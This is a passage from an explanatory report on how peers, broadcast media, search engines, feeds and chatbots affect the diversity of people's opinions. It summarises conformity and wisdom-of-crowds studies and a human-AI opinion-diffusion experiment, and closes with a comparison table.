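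Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) directly measured the spread of people's estimates in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the length of Switzerland's borders. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everybody's estimates, and some saw nothing. When students could see what others thought, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

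However, individuals can become more accurate even when the group's average doesn't. Suppose three people guess 60, 110 and 160, and the correct answer is 120. If each moves halfway to the group's average of 110, their guesses become 85, 110 and 135. The group's average is still wrong by 10, but the mean individual error falls from about 37 to 20. Simon Farrell made this point in a 2011 reply to the study, after reanalysing its data. Advice on a question like Ana's may not make people more accurate in this way.

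Visible disagreement can also protect people from pressure to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors on about a third of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the students' errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. A person who asks several friends may hear at least one of them disagree, whereas a chatbot usually gives advice in a single voice. It can list objections, but reading an objection may not have the same effect as meeting someone who believes it. None of the studies described here tested that difference.

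### Agreement inside separate circles

People readily influence each other but still disagree, partly because they mostly talk to a limited circle. Members of each circle become more alike, while differences between circles remain. For example, Ana's friends may persuade one another that family comes first, while Ema's friends persuade one another that a career does.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in Colorado in which 63 people discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Residents of liberal Boulder met separately from residents of conservative Colorado Springs. Opinions became more alike within the groups, but the gap between the two cities grew as the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Deliberative polls, which mix people with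 different views, have narrowed the gap between parties.

Separate social circles can preserve much of a population's diversity even when people conform within them. If half of the variance in people's priorities were within circles and half between them, the population's SD would still be 71% of its original value after everyone conformed completely to their own circle's average. A chatbot that gave everyone the same advice would reduce the SD to 70% after one conversation at an uptake of 0.3. A second conversation would reduce it to 49% if people kept the first change, whereas further conformity within the circles would have no effect.

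A shared adviser can therefore remove differences that conformity among friends leaves intact. It would remove fewer if its advice followed local habits, as models' advice on electric cars partly did. Real circles of friends also overlap, because people move house, marry outsiders and read the same newspapers, so they preserve less diversity than completely separate circles would.

### People and a chatbot in one network

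People who consult a chatbot still talk to their friends, so the two kinds of influence can combine. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of people, networks of AI agents, and networks with equal numbers of each. The AI was Grok-4-Fast, and the researchers did not tell participants which statements came from it.

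Each network had 25 positions in a five-by-five grid. At the start, 14 held a statement that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, and 11 held a statement against this. A participant assigned to one position saw its current statement and those of its neighbours, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The new version replaced the old one, and a different participant took over the position in each of the eight rounds.

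A language model classified each statement as supporting the claim (1), opposing it (−1) or neutral (0). The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of these scores, which started at about 0.99. They also measured how closely each position's score correlated with its neighbours' average.

| Network | Times run | Final polarisation | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
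| AI only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half AI | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Statements converged in all three kinds of network, most of all in the mixed one, where opposition to the claim disappeared. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the AI may have helped people with opposing views find common ground, though they call the results preliminary.

The difference in final polarisation between the human and mixed networks could easily be due to chance. It was 0.25, and the researchers ran each network only once. Across repeated runs of the AI-only networks with the same setup, final polarisation had a standard deviation of about 0.3, by a rough calculation from the published figures. If human networks vary as much as AI ones, a second run might well reverse the order.

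The instructions asked participants for the group's likely view instead of their own, which also encouraged agreement. When the researchers asked AI agents for their own opinions in a separate set of 21 runs, average polarisation ended at 0.57 instead of 0.36. They did not repeat that comparison with people. Because each person took part in only one round, the experiment tracked statements as they passed from one participant to the next, and can't show that anyone changed their mind.

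The most useful result for understanding advice may be the type of statement that survived. Neutral statements count as zero, so a network can become less polarised if everyone writes something cautious. One human example recommended a diverse diet, which few people would dispute but which barely answers the question. People who discuss their dilemmas partly through chatbots might likewise agree on careful wording while still making different choices.

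### How the channels compare

These influences can't be ranked by the size of their effects because the studies measured different outcomes over different periods. The Brazilian study measured births over years of regular viewing, Lorenz and colleagues measured guesses over five rounds, and most chatbot experiments measured opinions or values after about ten minutes.

Hewitt and colleagues made the closest comparison, between deliberative polls and chatbots, but even that was not randomised. In the table, a dagger (†) marks figures whose size can't be compared with figures in any other row.

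| Channel | Independent sources | Does everyone hear the same thing? | Does it answer back? | Is disagreement visible? | Best evidence on spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Many pages, but few ranking systems | Partly, since results depend on the search terms | Traditionally no | Yes, if people open several pages | People who began one point apart ended 0.55 points apart with shared search terms and 0.64 with their own † |
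| Feeds | Many authors, but few ranking systems | No, the selection is personal | The ranking responds to behaviour, and other users may reply | Sometimes | Mixed results on hostility between parties, with no direct measure of spread |
| Broadcast media | Few, sometimes only one | Mostly, within the area a station reaches | No | Only if programmes include it | Jensen and Oster report that 45–70% of a rural–urban gap closed †, but Iversen and Palmer-Jones found almost no effect on uneducated women's tolerance of violence |
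| Peers | Many, though friends influence one another | No, circles differ | Yes | Often, but less so in like-minded circles | The SD of policy opinions fell by 0.13 points in deliberative polls, which also included experts and briefing materials |
| Chatbots | Few, with similar leans | Answers are similar but partly follow the user | Yes | Only if the answer includes it | The SD of policy opinions rose by 0.10–0.11 points, not clearly different from the control group. Rankings of values did not detectably converge † |
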